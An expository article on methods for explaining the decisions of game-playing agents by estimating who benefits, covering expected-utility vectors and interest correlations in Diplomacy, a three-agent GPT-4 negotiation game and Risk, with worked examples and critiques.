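# Explaining the decisions of learning agents and language agents by who benefits

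## Background: games, utilities and three questions about a choice

One way to explain the choices of an artificial agent that acts among other agents is to look at who benefits from them. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and picks an action, such as a neural network that plays a board game or a language model that bargains in writing. A researcher estimates what the action does for the agent and for every other party, and often also works out which parties share interests. In the central work, *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to three games and tested them with human participants in two. A typical result is that a certain move helps one player, Turkey, and hurts another, Italy. It is harder to determine whether the agent made the move *because* it helps Turkey.

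### Utilities in a two-player game

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. A small invented game can introduce this vocabulary. Two neighbouring countries, North and South, choose their actions at the same time. North can support South's army or hold its own position, and South can advance or wait. In each cell, the first number is North's payoff and the second is South's.

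| | South advances | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| North supports | 4, 6 | 0, 4 |
| North holds | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action an agent may take. If South's policy is to advance three times in four and North supports, North gets 4 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, which averages to 3. South gets 6 or 4 with the same probabilities, which averages to 5.5. An expected utility vector lists the average utility each agent gets when one agent takes a given action. The vector for North's support is (3, 5.5), and the vector for holding is (2, 0.5). Supporting is better for both countries, but South gains 5 from it and North only 1.

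Few games end after a single move, so the number in a cell has to stand for the future as well. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definitions. A reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and a value function estimates the total future reward the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps to its policy. Orner and colleagues add the two together. The utility of an outcome for one agent is the reward it has just received plus the value of the state that follows, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 which makes later rewards count for less. North's payoff of 4 might consist of 1 for a town it takes at once and 3 for a stronger position afterwards. For any agent *j*, the expected utility of an action *a* by agent *i* is then

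*u*ⱼ(*a*) = E[ *R*ⱼ + γ · *V*ⱼ(*s*′) ]

where *R*ⱼ is agent *j*'s reward, *V*ⱼ its value function and *s*′ the next state. The average E runs over whatever the other agents may do under their policies, or under the policies that the researcher assumes they follow. That assumption carries a lot of weight. If South in fact advances only one time in four, the vector for support becomes (1, 4.5) and the vector for holding (2, 1.5), so that North now loses by helping.

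Games are classified by how the players' payoffs relate. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome, as the members of a team do. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. North and South are in a mixed-motive game because both prefer a supported advance (4, 6) to holding and waiting (2, 2), but they disagree about whether North should support South when South waits (0, 4).

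Most research on game-playing programs has focused on two-player zero-sum games such as Go and chess. One reason, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), is that in these games an agent can work out in advance a solution that guarantees it a certain result against any opponent. With more than two players, the distinction between zero-sum and mixed-motive games is less clear. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues trained their agents on a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the seven players' rewards always add up to 1. Any two players can still both gain at the expense of the other five, so the motives between them are mixed.

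### Effect, aim and cause

Suppose an observer sees North support South and calculates the vector (3, 5.5). Under the observer's assumptions, the vector gives the action's effect on each party. Two questions remain open, namely what North is aiming at and what caused North to choose this action over the other. The same effect is compatible with very different aims and causes.

Three versions of North can make the same choice for different reasons. Selfish North picks the action that gives it the higher expected utility, preferring 3 to 2. Kind North adds South's utility to its own and prefers 8.5 to 2.5. List-reading North picks the first order on the list of legal orders, which happens to be "support". All three support South, with the same expected utility vector. If South advances only one time in four, and all three versions know it, selfish North holds, because 2 is more than 1. Kind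 North still supports, because 5.5 is more than 3.5, and so does list-reading North. To tell these last two apart, the observer has to change something unrelated to payoffs, such as which order is listed first. If "hold" is first, only list-reading North switches from "support" to "hold".

List-reading North has a cause for its choice but no aim that concerns the payoffs. Aim and cause can also differ in an agent that has such an aim. For example, if selfish North expects South to advance three times in four when the true figure is one in four, it supports South. On average, this lowers North's payoff by 1 and raises South's by 3. North's aim was to increase its own payoff throughout, but the mistaken estimate led it to support South. An observer who knew the correct probabilities and inferred motive from benefit would conclude that North had been generous.

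### From shared taxis to rival agents

The research behind these methods began with systems that decide for several people with conflicting preferences. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of "explainable decisions in multi-agent environments", or xMASE. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, is also an author of the 2025 paper. Explainable AI had mainly dealt with systems whose goal everyone agrees on, such as a classifier that should make as few errors as possible. When preferences conflict, the user may not know what the system maximises, because that depends on what the other people want.

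Kraus and colleagues described a ride-sharing service that offers Bob a taxi with Alice. The ride takes 30 minutes, costs him $25 and drops Alice first, which may annoy him. The service could tell him that her stop adds only 5 minutes to his trip, that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to hers, that she teaches at eight, or that sharing saves him $10. All of these explanations are about who gains and who loses. Kraus and colleagues wanted the system to generate several candidate explanations and select the one that would most increase the particular user's satisfaction. They assumed the candidates would be true, and they raised privacy as a difficulty. In a second example, a scheduling program makes Bob teach from three to four because Alice cannot work after two, and it is not obvious that Bob should be told about Alice's constraints.

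Satisfaction is a weak test of whether an explanation gives the cause of a decision, though it is a reasonable goal for a taxi service. All the statements about Bob's taxi could be true even if at most one of them describes something that affected the routing algorithm's choice, and the statement that pleases Bob most may not be that one. An engineer could at least check by looking up what the taxi algorithm optimises. With a trained neural network, the engineer could know the reward and still not know how the network picks a move.

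That proposal also differs from the later work in having a single planner, the taxi service, which knows, or can ask for, the preferences of the people it serves. In a game, each agent chooses for itself, and the researcher has to estimate what the outcome is worth to everyone. Research moved towards games in stages. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) still found that explainable reinforcement learning mostly dealt with one agent at a time. They offered summaries of how agents cooperate and the order in which they carry out tasks, as well as verbal answers to questions about the agents' behaviour.

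Orner and colleagues complained that work on several agents had so far concentrated on cooperative settings. Shapley values, for instance, divide a team's result among its members, so they require a team and a shared result. In a mixed-motive game, each agent usually has its own payoff, and agents that cooperate while it suits them may become adversaries. Orner and colleagues found a few earlier studies that had used explanation methods in such a game, but these concentrated on coordination and left out the competition between agents. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and the new methods fall mainly into the last group.

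Orner and colleagues require an explanation to cover three levels. They illustrate all three with one turn of Diplomacy, in which Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople and also attacks Italian-held Venice.

- The strategic level is that an agent's utility depends on the decisions of others as well as its own. Whether Austria gets into Venice depends on the orders Italy gives in the same turn.
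- The situational level is that the state of the game and the policies of the players can favour cooperation or competition between particular agents. Italy is at odds with both Austria and Turkey, which gives those two something to cooperate about.
- The diplomatic level is that actions carry information which can influence later play. Austria's orders signal friendliness to Turkey and hostility to Italy, without a word exchanged.

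Their two main tools for this are Strategy-Based Utility Explanations (SBUE), which display the expected utility vector of an action, and Shared Interests Correlation Analysis (SICA), which measures how closely the utilities of two agents rise and fall together. Of effect, aim and cause, the strategic and diplomatic levels both concern effects, some immediate and some delayed. The situational level comes closer to aims because it concerns incentives, but Austria can have an incentive to cooperate with Turkey even if its policy does not respond to that incentive.

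### The three test games

In Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer published in 1959, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Certain provinces are supply centres, and a player who holds more of them can build more armies and fleets. Every turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a unit can overcome resistance only with the support of another unit, which may belong to another player.

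In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place, so neither gets in. If a second French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France wins by two to one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles, the support fails and both armies stay where they were. Germany could not have kept France out of Burgundy without Italy. In the full game, the players negotiate before each turn. These experiments use "no-press" Diplomacy, which forbids all talk, so players can communicate only through their orders.

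The standard map has 34 supply centres, as Anthony and colleagues state, and a player wins with 18, a majority. Orner and colleagues mistakenly give the total as 36, but the seven players' totals printed on the board they showed to participants in their own study (8, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2) add up to 34.

The agent in this game is a neural network that Anthony and colleagues had trained, first to imitate human play from about 116,000 recorded games and then to improve by playing against itself. During self-play, a search procedure drew 16 candidate sets of orders for each power and two samples of what the other six powers might do, then picked the candidate with the best predicted result for that power. The network learned to reproduce these picks, and the cycle repeated. The reward was 1 for a win or, if a game stopped early, each power's share of the supply centres. The reward does not depend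 on how well other powers do, except that a centre held by one power is unavailable to the rest.

Nevertheless, training on this reward made the networks substantially more likely to support other powers' moves, though less likely to support their defences. A purely selfish reward can evidently lead an agent to help others. But some helpful orders may not serve the agent's own interest, because the network may also carry over habits from the imitation stage. One network at that stage sometimes ordered all its units to hold, turn after turn. Anthony and colleagues traced this to people who had abandoned their games, since the records show an absent player as one who always holds. A neighbour can profit from such passivity, but the network was copying absent players, not deliberately helping the neighbour or pursuing a plan of its own. Further training easily corrects this habit, but it probably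 doesn't remove every other one.

Orner and colleagues designed Communicate Out of Prison, a game with conversation. Three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, are suspected of a robbery. In each of four rounds, every agent sends one private message to one of the others. Then all three simultaneously declare each of the other two innocent or guilty. An accusation normally gives the accused ten years in prison, but if two agents declare each other innocent and both accuse the third, the third agent's own accusations do not count. Each agent's payoff is the negative of its years in prison.

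| Announcements | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone declares everyone innocent | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| *a* accuses *b*; nobody else accuses anyone | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| *a* and *b* clear each other and accuse *c* | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| *b* clears *a* and accuses *c*; *a* accuses both | 0 | −10 or −20 | −20 |
| Everyone accuses both others | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Orner and colleagues observe that accusing both others is a dominant strategy if one looks only at the announcement round. Their full payoff tables show that it is weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than an alternative and sometimes does better. The other two agents can combine their announcements in 16 ways. Accusing both beats clearing both in five of these and ties in eleven. It beats accusing only one of the others in two and ties in fourteen.

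Talk matters because of these ties. Suppose *a* and *b* have agreed to blame *c*, and *b* keeps the bargain. Then *a* goes free whether or not it also accuses *b*, but its accusation would add 10 or 20 years to *b*'s sentence. *a* gains from betrayal only if *b* has accused *a*, and *c* has accused *b* and cleared *a*. An agent therefore risks little by sparing its partner, and its own sentence depends mostly on whom the others accuse. If all three play the dominant strategy, they each get 20 years, the worst result in the game. If two of them unite, they both go free, and no agent can then do better by changing only its own announcement. The payoffs are the same for each of the three possible pairs, so the agents have to settle which pair forms by talking.

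The agents here are copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with personalities that the researchers wrote into their instructions. The "con-artist" is manipulative and selfish and somewhat wants to harm others. The "simple-person" is trusting, cares a lot about other people and finds it hard to forget a lie. The "politician" is shrewd and selfish but fairly honest, prefers simple and nice partners, and dislikes manipulators. No agent knows the others' types. Two people who read the messages from 20 games, with names changed and announcements hidden, identified the types correctly 87 and 93 per cent of the time, so the agents' messages did fit their assigned personalities.

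Across 40 games, the con-artist accused both others 31 times. The politician accused only the con-artist in 35 games, and the simple-person did so in 33. The con-artist received sentences totalling 660 years, the politician 140 and the simple-person 120. Whatever the others announce, accusing both never does worse, so the con-artist cannot have lost because of those 31 accusations. It lost because the other two turned against it in the conversation. The politician's instructions made this likely by setting it against manipulative people from the start, so the totals are weak evidence about how manipulation fares in general. These agents' aims are written down, unlike the Diplomacy network's. But an instruction to care about others does not show that care produced a given message, because GPT-4 also has habits from its training.

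Risk, the third game, is also a contest for territory on a map. Orner and colleagues gave it less attention and used a simplified version in which players reinforce their positions and attack but do not trade cards for armies. The part of the study that they evaluated used four players. Players act in turn, and an attack may succeed or fail by chance. The agents follow hand-written rules, and another set of rules estimates how good a position is for each player. Risk is the only one of the three games in which someone could, in principle, find out what caused a move by reading the program.

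## Estimating what an action does for each agent

The expected utility vector for North is easy to calculate by hand because South has only two actions. Anthony and colleagues estimate that Diplomacy players have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions in a single turn, which is too many to evaluate individually. Strategy-Based Utility Explanations (SBUE) instead estimate the vector from a sample. A computer simulates the next turn many times, keeping the agent's action fixed, and averages the results for each player.

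### The simulation step by step

Suppose someone wants an explanation of Austria's orders this turn. The procedure of Orner and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Fix Austria's orders and start from the current position.
2. Draw orders for the other six powers at random, using the probabilities in their policies.
3. Apply the rules of the game to all seven sets of orders, which gives the next position.
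4. For each power, add the reward it has just received to the discounted value of the new position.
5. Go back to the original position and repeat. After *k* runs, average the results for each power separately.

For power *j*, the estimate is

SBUEⱼ(*a*) = (1/*k*) · Σ [ *R*ⱼ + γ · *V*ⱼ(*s*′) ]

where the sum runs over the *k* simulated turns and *s*′ is the position at the end of each. As *k* grows, the estimate approaches the expected utility. If North supports South and South happens to advance in five runs out of eight, North averages 2.5 and South 5.25, while the exact vector is (3, 5.5).

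Orner and colleagues wrote one simulation routine for this and their other tools. It takes a starting position, a number of runs, a depth (how many turns to play) and a list of constraints, each naming an action and the turn on which the agent must take it. On each turn it draws actions for all the agents, then overwrites any that a constraint fixes. It discounts later turns by multiplying the reward on turn *d*, counting from zero, by γ to the power *d* and the value of the next position by γ to the power *d* + 1. With no constraints, it simulates free play. SBUE needs one constraint and a depth of 1. The pseudo-code in the appendix gives a depth of 0, but this must be a slip, because the routine would then play no turns and have nothing to average.

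With a depth of 1, the simulation covers only the turn in question. Any effect of Austria's orders on Turkey two years later counts only if it is reflected in the value function's estimate of the next position.

Orner and colleagues also give each entry of the vector a second meaning. Turkey's entry is the good or harm that Austria's orders do to Turkey on average, and the researchers define this same number as what Austria *communicates* to Turkey by those orders. By this definition, a friendly signal is a beneficial action that the other side can see. But benefit and signal can differ. If Austria supports a Turkish move that Italy is almost certain to block, the support does Turkey little good on average, yet a human playing Turkey would probably still take it as a friendly gesture. Conversely, Austria may withdraw an army from the Turkish border because it needs the army elsewhere, which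 helps Turkey without expressing any goodwill. According to Anthony and colleagues, the network's input includes recent orders as well as the board, so its value estimates could reflect gestures to some extent, but only if gestures helped to predict results in the games it learned from.

### From choosing moves to explaining them

SBUE grew out of a procedure for choosing moves, Simulation Action Value Estimation (SAVE), which Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) described in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Their agents could agree on contracts about their next moves and had to predict how a move would turn out. SAVE samples several sets of orders for the other players, combines each with the move under consideration, and averages the value network's estimates for the resulting positions. Kramár and colleagues point out that the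 same calculation gives an estimate for any other player. SBUE does this for all players at once, adds the immediate reward and the discount factor, and shows the result to a person. The added reward makes no difference in the middle of a Diplomacy game, because the network receives a reward only when a game ends.

The more important difference is that Kramár and colleagues built agents that use such estimates to choose their moves, and some of these agents also consider another player's estimated value. For instance, when a player breaks a contract, a "sanctioning" agent starts ranking its moves by its own estimated value minus the offender's. Harm to the offender is then part of the reason for the move, which anyone can confirm from the formula.

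SBUE calculates an action's value to another player in much the same way, but it does so after the policy has chosen the action, and the policy may never have used that value. The Diplomacy network probably didn't, because the search that trained it ranked Austria's candidate orders only by their value to Austria. But the vector of values would look the same if the search had also given weight to Turkey's value.

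### Where the values come from

Since the simulation stops after one turn, most of an SBUE estimate usually comes from the value function, which Orner and colleagues had to obtain differently for each game.

For Diplomacy, they reused the value network of Anthony and colleagues, which had learned to predict the results of games. They chose the version trained with FPPI-2, a method in which each new network learns to respond to a mixture of its predecessors. An estimate of 0.2 for Turkey means roughly a one-in-five chance of winning if all seven powers keep playing much as these networks do.

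GPT-4 has no such network. To estimate the value of a point in a conversation of Communicate Out of Prison, Orner and colleagues repeatedly had the three agents play from there to the final announcements, then averaged the prison sentences. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random trials. Its advantage over the Diplomacy network is that every run reaches an actual result, so no part of the future depends on a learned prediction. But it is much slower, because GPT-4 must write all the remaining messages for all three agents in each run.

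In Risk, hand-written rules score the position for each player. Dice decide whether an attack succeeds, so the estimate averages over success and failure. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.6. If the attacker scores 10 and the defender 5 after a success, and the attacker scores 7 and the defender 8 after a failure, the expected scores are 8.8 for the attacker and 6.2 for the defender. Orner and colleagues could have calculated such averages directly from the odds, but they ran simulations here too, to keep the method the same across games.

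Orner and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written scores often fail to respond to small changes in a position. In Diplomacy, a score that only counts supply centres would give Turkey the same number whether or not Austria had moved an army up to protect it, as long as no centre changed hands that turn. An explanation based on this score would show that Austria's move had no effect on Turkey. A zero in the vector can therefore mean either that an action has no effect on a player or that the score is too coarse to register the effect.

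### How many simulations are enough

More runs give a steadier average but take proportionally longer. Orner and colleagues tested how many runs they needed in Diplomacy. They computed the vector for an action with 2,500 samples and treated the result as the true value, then estimated the vector again with samples of several different sizes. For each power, they measured the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared distance between the estimates and that value. In the positions they examined, the error fell quickly and a relatively small sample was enough. This is encouraging given the number of possible actions, but expected, because the precision of an average depends on how much the outcomes vary and on the number of samples, not on how many actions exist. In the game of North and South, North's payoff from supporting has a standard deviation of about 1.73,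 so the typical error is 0.17 after 100 runs and 0.035 after 2,500.

The test measures only the error from random sampling. The reference value comes from the same policies and value network as the smaller samples, so if the network consistently overrates Turkey's position, all the estimates will converge to the same wrong value just as quickly.

A user usually wants to know whether one action is better for a given agent than another, and the errors in the two estimates can add up. Suppose Italy attacks Austria half the time, an attack lowers Austria's chance of winning by 0.2 whatever Austria does, and Austria's two candidate moves differ by only 0.02 in their effect on that chance. With 100 separate runs for each move, random variation in Italy's attacks gives the estimated difference a typical error of 0.014, almost as large as the true difference. If both moves are tested against the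 same 100 draws of Italy's orders, the effects of Italy's attacks cancel out and the estimated difference is exactly 0.02.

Anthony and colleagues used this trick in training, testing all of a player's candidate moves against the same sampled opponent orders. Kramár and colleagues likewise reused samples when they compared the prospects with and without a contract. The routine in Orner and colleagues' paper, however, draws new replies on every call, so small differences between two of its vectors deserve more caution than the convergence of a single vector suggests.

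### A friendly and a hostile message

The clearest example of an SBUE comparison comes from Communicate Out of Prison. Orner and colleagues wrote two messages from the politician to the simple-person, one friendly, along the lines of "let's work together", and one extremely hostile. They estimated each agent's average payoff, in years of prison, after each message. The last row of the table is the first row minus the second.

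| | Con-artist | Simple-person | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly message | −17 | −2 | −5 |
| Hostile message | 0 | −18 | −14 |
| Friendly minus hostile | −17 | +16 | +9 |

Compared with the hostile message, the friendly one shortens the simple-person's sentence by 16 years and the politician's by 9, but lengthens the con-artist's by 17. The three agents together serve 24 years instead of 32, consistent with Orner and colleagues' expectation that the friendly message would have a better outcome.

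Sampling error is unlikely to explain differences of this size. Payoffs lie between 0 and −20, so their standard deviation is at most 10. Even with only 25 runs per message, the typical error of a difference would be below 3 years. But the test was easy, because Orner and colleagues chose two messages at opposite extremes, in a game where the politician's instructions already inclined it towards simple and nice partners. Any useful method would tell these messages apart, so the result does not show how well SBUE handles two ordinary messages that differ in tone.

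The example also shows that an action helps or harms an agent only in comparison with another action. The friendly message helps the simple-person only because the other message is worse for them. Its own three numbers are all negative, so someone who saw only that row might conclude that it hurts everybody. Suppose the politician had a third message, with average payoffs of −12, −1 and −3. Compared with this one, the friendly message leaves the con-artist 5 years worse off, the simple-person 1 and the politician 2, so it harms all of them even though its own consequences have not changed.

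Doing nothing is a poor baseline for estimating what an action does for each agent. The rules of this game require every agent to send a message in every round, so no agent can stay silent. In Diplomacy, a player can order all units to hold, but this often badly hurts that player and helps the neighbours. Compared with holding, almost any sensible set of orders would count as harming the neighbours. To claim that Austria helped Turkey, an observer has to say what else Austria might have done and justify using that alternative as the baseline.

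### Finding an alternative action

Orner and colleagues always show users at least two actions to compare. They follow the philosopher Peter Lipton, who wrote about explaining why one thing happened rather than another, which is called contrastive explanation. In Communicate Out of Prison, the researchers only need to write a second message. In Diplomacy, a full alternative needs an order for every unit, and few users would want to write one.

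Changing a single order is not a solution either, because the units work together. In France's attack on Burgundy, for example, the army in Paris moves and the unit in Marseilles supports it. If a user asks what would have happened had the army in Paris stayed put, and the program changes only that order, Marseilles still supports an attack that never happens. Nobody would play like that, so the comparison would make the original orders look better than they were.

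The method therefore lets the user state a partial request, such as "the army in Paris must not move to Burgundy", and searches for complete sets of orders that fit. The program draws many sets of orders from the agent's own policy and keeps those that satisfy the request, differ from the original orders, and have an estimated probability above a threshold κ. This gives a set of feasible alternatives that the agent might plausibly have played. The program then scores each one,

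score = α · similarity + β · *u*ᵢ

where similarity to the original orders runs from 0 to 1, *u*ᵢ is the expected utility for the acting agent, and α and β are weights that the researchers choose. The alternative with the highest score goes to the user. The request may also be empty, and the program then returns a similar set of orders that does well for the agent.

In one comparison from the study, two versions of Austria's six orders differ in only one order. Austria's army in Bulgaria supports a Turkish fleet moving into Constantinople in the first version, and moves into Constantinople itself in the second. Compared with the second version, the first benefits Turkey by the full difference between being helped and being attacked. If the army had held its position in the second version, the first would still look helpful to Turkey, but presumably much less so.

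The weights matter for the same reason. Suppose two feasible alternatives remain after a request. The first has a similarity of 0.8 and is worth 0.20 to Austria; the second has a similarity of 0.5 and is worth 0.30. With α and β both equal to 1, the first scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.8. If β is 5, the second scores higher, by 2.0 to 1.8. Now suppose Turkey's expected utility is 0.15 under Austria's original orders, 0.10 under the first alternative and 0.18 under the second. The user learns that Austria's orders help Turkey by 0.05 if β is 1, but that they hurt Turkey by 0.03 if β is 5. Both statements are correct, but the user might never find out that the one they saw depended on the weights.

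The score includes only the acting agent's utility. This suits a user who wants to play well, since such a user has little interest in bad moves. It is less suitable for judging whether Austria was considerate. It would help to see the options Austria passed up that were better for Turkey, but an option that is good for Turkey and bad for Austria will tend to score badly. Someone studying consideration could search the same feasible set for the action that is best for Turkey and see how much Austria would have lost by taking it.

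### Showing the likely replies

An expected utility vector doesn't show how the gains and losses come about, so Orner and colleagues add a display of what the other agents will probably do. The program runs the same simulations with the explained action held fixed and picks each agent's most common reply. In Diplomacy, users see these replies as arrows on the map, along with the resulting board. In Risk, the program continues until every player has acted once. In Communicate Out of Prison, it continues to the end of the game and shows the whole conversation and its result.

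This is easy to understand, but following the most common reply at each step may not lead to the most common result. Suppose the simple-person answers a message in one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The con-artist goes free after the first answer and goes to prison after either of the others. The display follows the first answer and shows the con-artist going free, although it goes to prison in 60 per cent of games. Orner and colleagues know that their method is greedy, meaning that it takes the most likely step each time without looking ahead. They accept this because searching for the most probable full course of a game would take too much computation.

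Orner and colleagues also found a case in which the greedy display was badly misleading. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 always continues with the piece of text to which it assigns the highest probability. They used this setting to generate the "most likely" conversation, and in one case it ended with the con-artist free and the other two in prison for 20 years each. Under the payoff tables, this can happen only if the con-artist accuses both the others and they accuse each other. When the same game continued at a temperature of 0.7, which the agents use in ordinary play, the results tended to resemble one another, but this one never occurred. Orner and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding is insufficient and that the problem needs more research.

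The failure is more than an unlucky example, because GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 follows a different policy from GPT-4 at 0.7, and the differences build up over several rounds of messages. In this game, the expected utility vector describes the agents as they play, at 0.7, while the displayed conversation comes from agents at 0, which don't play in the experiment. A user who sees both can't tell that they describe different agents. A simple remedy would be to group the conversations produced at 0.7 by result and show a typical one from the largest group.

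### When the assumptions are wrong

More runs reduce sampling error but not errors in the assumptions, such as those about the other agents' policies. In the game of North and South, the vector can change sign when South is less likely to advance than the observer believes. For a larger example, Kramár and colleagues built an agent for their negotiation experiments called the Conditional Deviator, which agrees to contracts and then breaks them whenever a simulation of the next turn shows a gain. In the simulation, it assumes that its partner keeps the contract. Against partners that did keep their contracts and ignored betrayal, it won two or three times as often as they did. But once sanctioning agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

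The deviator's estimates for the next turn may have been quite accurate in both cases, but they left out retaliation in later turns. The value network was trained on games without talk or contracts, and Kramár and colleagues kept it fixed afterwards, so it could not have learned that a broken promise would turn a neighbour into an enemy. SBUE in Diplomacy relies on the same kind of fixed value network and the same one-turn simulation. It will miss the later harm to a player who commits an unfriendly act if the other players hold grudges that the network's training partners did not, and the later rewards of a friendly act among players who return favours.

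Explanations of people's choices would face this problem because we don't have access to a person's policy. Other methods make different assumptions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), which also explains agents by simulating alternatives, assumes that each agent is trying to reach a goal that the other agents generally cannot observe.

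Even a correct assumption about the other agents can mislead if the agent being explained did not share it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explanations of an agent's behaviour, of its outcomes, and of predictions about those outcomes. In its example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination, but it uses only the directions. An observer can use the distances to predict how well the journey will go, but the distances do not affect where the car turns.

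SBUE is a prediction of this kind, and in Communicate Out of Prison the observer does know more than the agent. The simulation runs the con-artist and the simple-person each with its own instructions, while the politician has to guess from their messages which is which. The estimate that the friendly message saves 9 years therefore relies on information the politician lacks. The politician might have expected the message to save far more or far less, and its aim would depend on that expectation.

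The value function raises a similar difficulty. Measuring what Austria's orders really do for Turkey calls for a value function without errors, but explaining what Austria was after calls for Austria's own estimates, errors included, just as explaining why North supported South requires knowing about North's mistaken forecast. In Diplomacy, the value network helped to select the moves that the policy network learned to copy, so its mistakes about Austria's prospects have probably affected Austria's play. Austria's own entry in the vector may therefore reflect what the training favoured fairly well, even where it predicts the outcome badly. Errors in Turkey's entry don't help to explain Austria's play in this way, because Austria's moves were never selected for their value to Turkey.

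### Standardised scores

The remaining difficulty comes from converting the utilities to z-scores, which Orner and colleagues sometimes do because a change of 0.01 in the estimated chance of winning means little to most users. They simulate free play from the same position, then subtract the mean of each player's utility in those simulations and divide by the standard deviation. A score of +1 means that the player does one standard deviation better than it usually would from this position.

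Users cannot compare such scores between players. If Turkey's chance of winning usually varies by 0.01 and an Austrian order raises it by 0.01, Turkey scores +1. If Italy's chance usually varies by 0.10 and the same order lowers it by 0.05, Italy scores −0.5. Italy loses five times as much as Turkey gains, but the scores make the order appear to help Turkey more than it hurts Italy. Users can still compare two actions for the same player, as long as both scores use the same mean and standard deviation.

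Adding up z-scores to judge whether an action is good for everyone together would be a mistake for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues faced a related problem when their agents weighed their own prospects against a partner's, because strong and weak players have very different chances of winning. They multiplied the partner's value by the ratio of the two players' estimated values without a deal. An agent with a chance of 0.20 and a partner with 0.05 would count each point of the partner's value four times, before applying a further weight for how much the partner's interest should matter. This exchange rate is defensible, but it depends on a decision about how to compare players, which can't be derived from the simulation.

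Standardising also implicitly introduces an alternative action. The mean comes from free play, in which the agent follows its usual policy, so the score compares the action with what the agent usually does. In the game of North and South, with South advancing three times in four, North's support is worth 5 more to South than holding. If North supports only one time in ten, South's average utility in free play is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.73, and the supporting move gives South a score of 2.6. If North supports nine times in ten, South's average is 5, the standard deviation is the same, and the move scores only 0.3, although South gains just as much from it. On this scale, a neighbour's help will therefore look nearly neutral if it helps almost every time and generous if it rarely helps.

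## Measuring whose interests run together

An expected utility vector describes one action by one agent. If Austria's orders help Turkey, the explanation also depends on whether the two tend to do well in the same futures, which would make Turkey a natural partner rather than a rival. Orner and colleagues measure this with Shared Interests Correlation Analysis (SICA).

### Correlations from free play

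The method uses the same simulation routine as SBUE but fixes nobody's action. With *k* runs of one turn and *p* agents, the result is a table of utilities with *k* rows and *p* columns. For each pair of columns, the program then calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient,

*r*ᵢⱼ = Σ (*u*ᵢ − *ū*ᵢ)(*u*ⱼ − *ū*ⱼ) / √[ Σ (*u*ᵢ − *ū*ᵢ)² · Σ (*u*ⱼ − *ū*ⱼ)² ]

where the sums run over the simulated games and *ū* is an agent's average utility. The coefficient lies between −1 and +1. It is positive if the two agents tend to be above their averages in the same runs.

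For example, suppose that in the game of North and South, North supports half the time, South advances three times in four, and eight runs happen to match these probabilities exactly. North's average is then 2.5 and South's is 3.

| Outcome | Runs | North's payoff | South's payoff | North's deviation | South's deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North supports, South advances | 3 | 4 | 6 | +1.5 | +3 | +4.5 |
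| North supports, South waits | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2.5 | +1 | −2.5 |
| North holds, South advances | 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | +1.5 |
| North holds, South waits | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

Over the eight runs, the products add up to 16. The squared deviations add up to 14 for North and 56 for South, and the square root of 14 × 56 is 28. The correlation is therefore 16/28, or 0.57.

An estimated correlation near zero has a typical error of about 1/√*k*, which is 0.1 for 100 runs and 0.02 for 2,500. To find out how many runs Diplomacy needs, Orner and colleagues estimated the full correlation matrix 50 times at each of several sample sizes and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional. They judged that a reasonable number of runs was enough in the positions they examined. But the similarity is inflated if the lists include the diagonal of the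 matrix, where each power has a correlation of 1 with itself, because 7 of the 49 entries then always agree. Even if the other 42 were pure noise with a typical size of 0.17, the similarity would be about 0.85.

### Positive, negative and near-zero values

Orner and colleagues attribute the coefficients to the environment and the policies of all the agents together. In their reading, a strongly positive value indicates circumstances that lead to mutual benefit and cooperation, and a strongly negative value indicates conflicting interests. A value near zero may come from indifference or from inconsistent or nonlinear effects. They add that the value measures the "friendliness" of two agents only when one agent's actions can influence the other's payoff.

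The proviso is weaker than it sounds. If South advances three times in four, selfish North, kind North and list-reading North all support South every time. North gets 4 and South gets 6 when South advances, and they get 0 and 4 when it doesn't. The correlation between their payoffs is therefore +1, and even list-reading North would look like a perfect friend. North's actions can influence South's payoff, but they didn't produce this correlation, because North did the same thing in every run and only South's actions varied.

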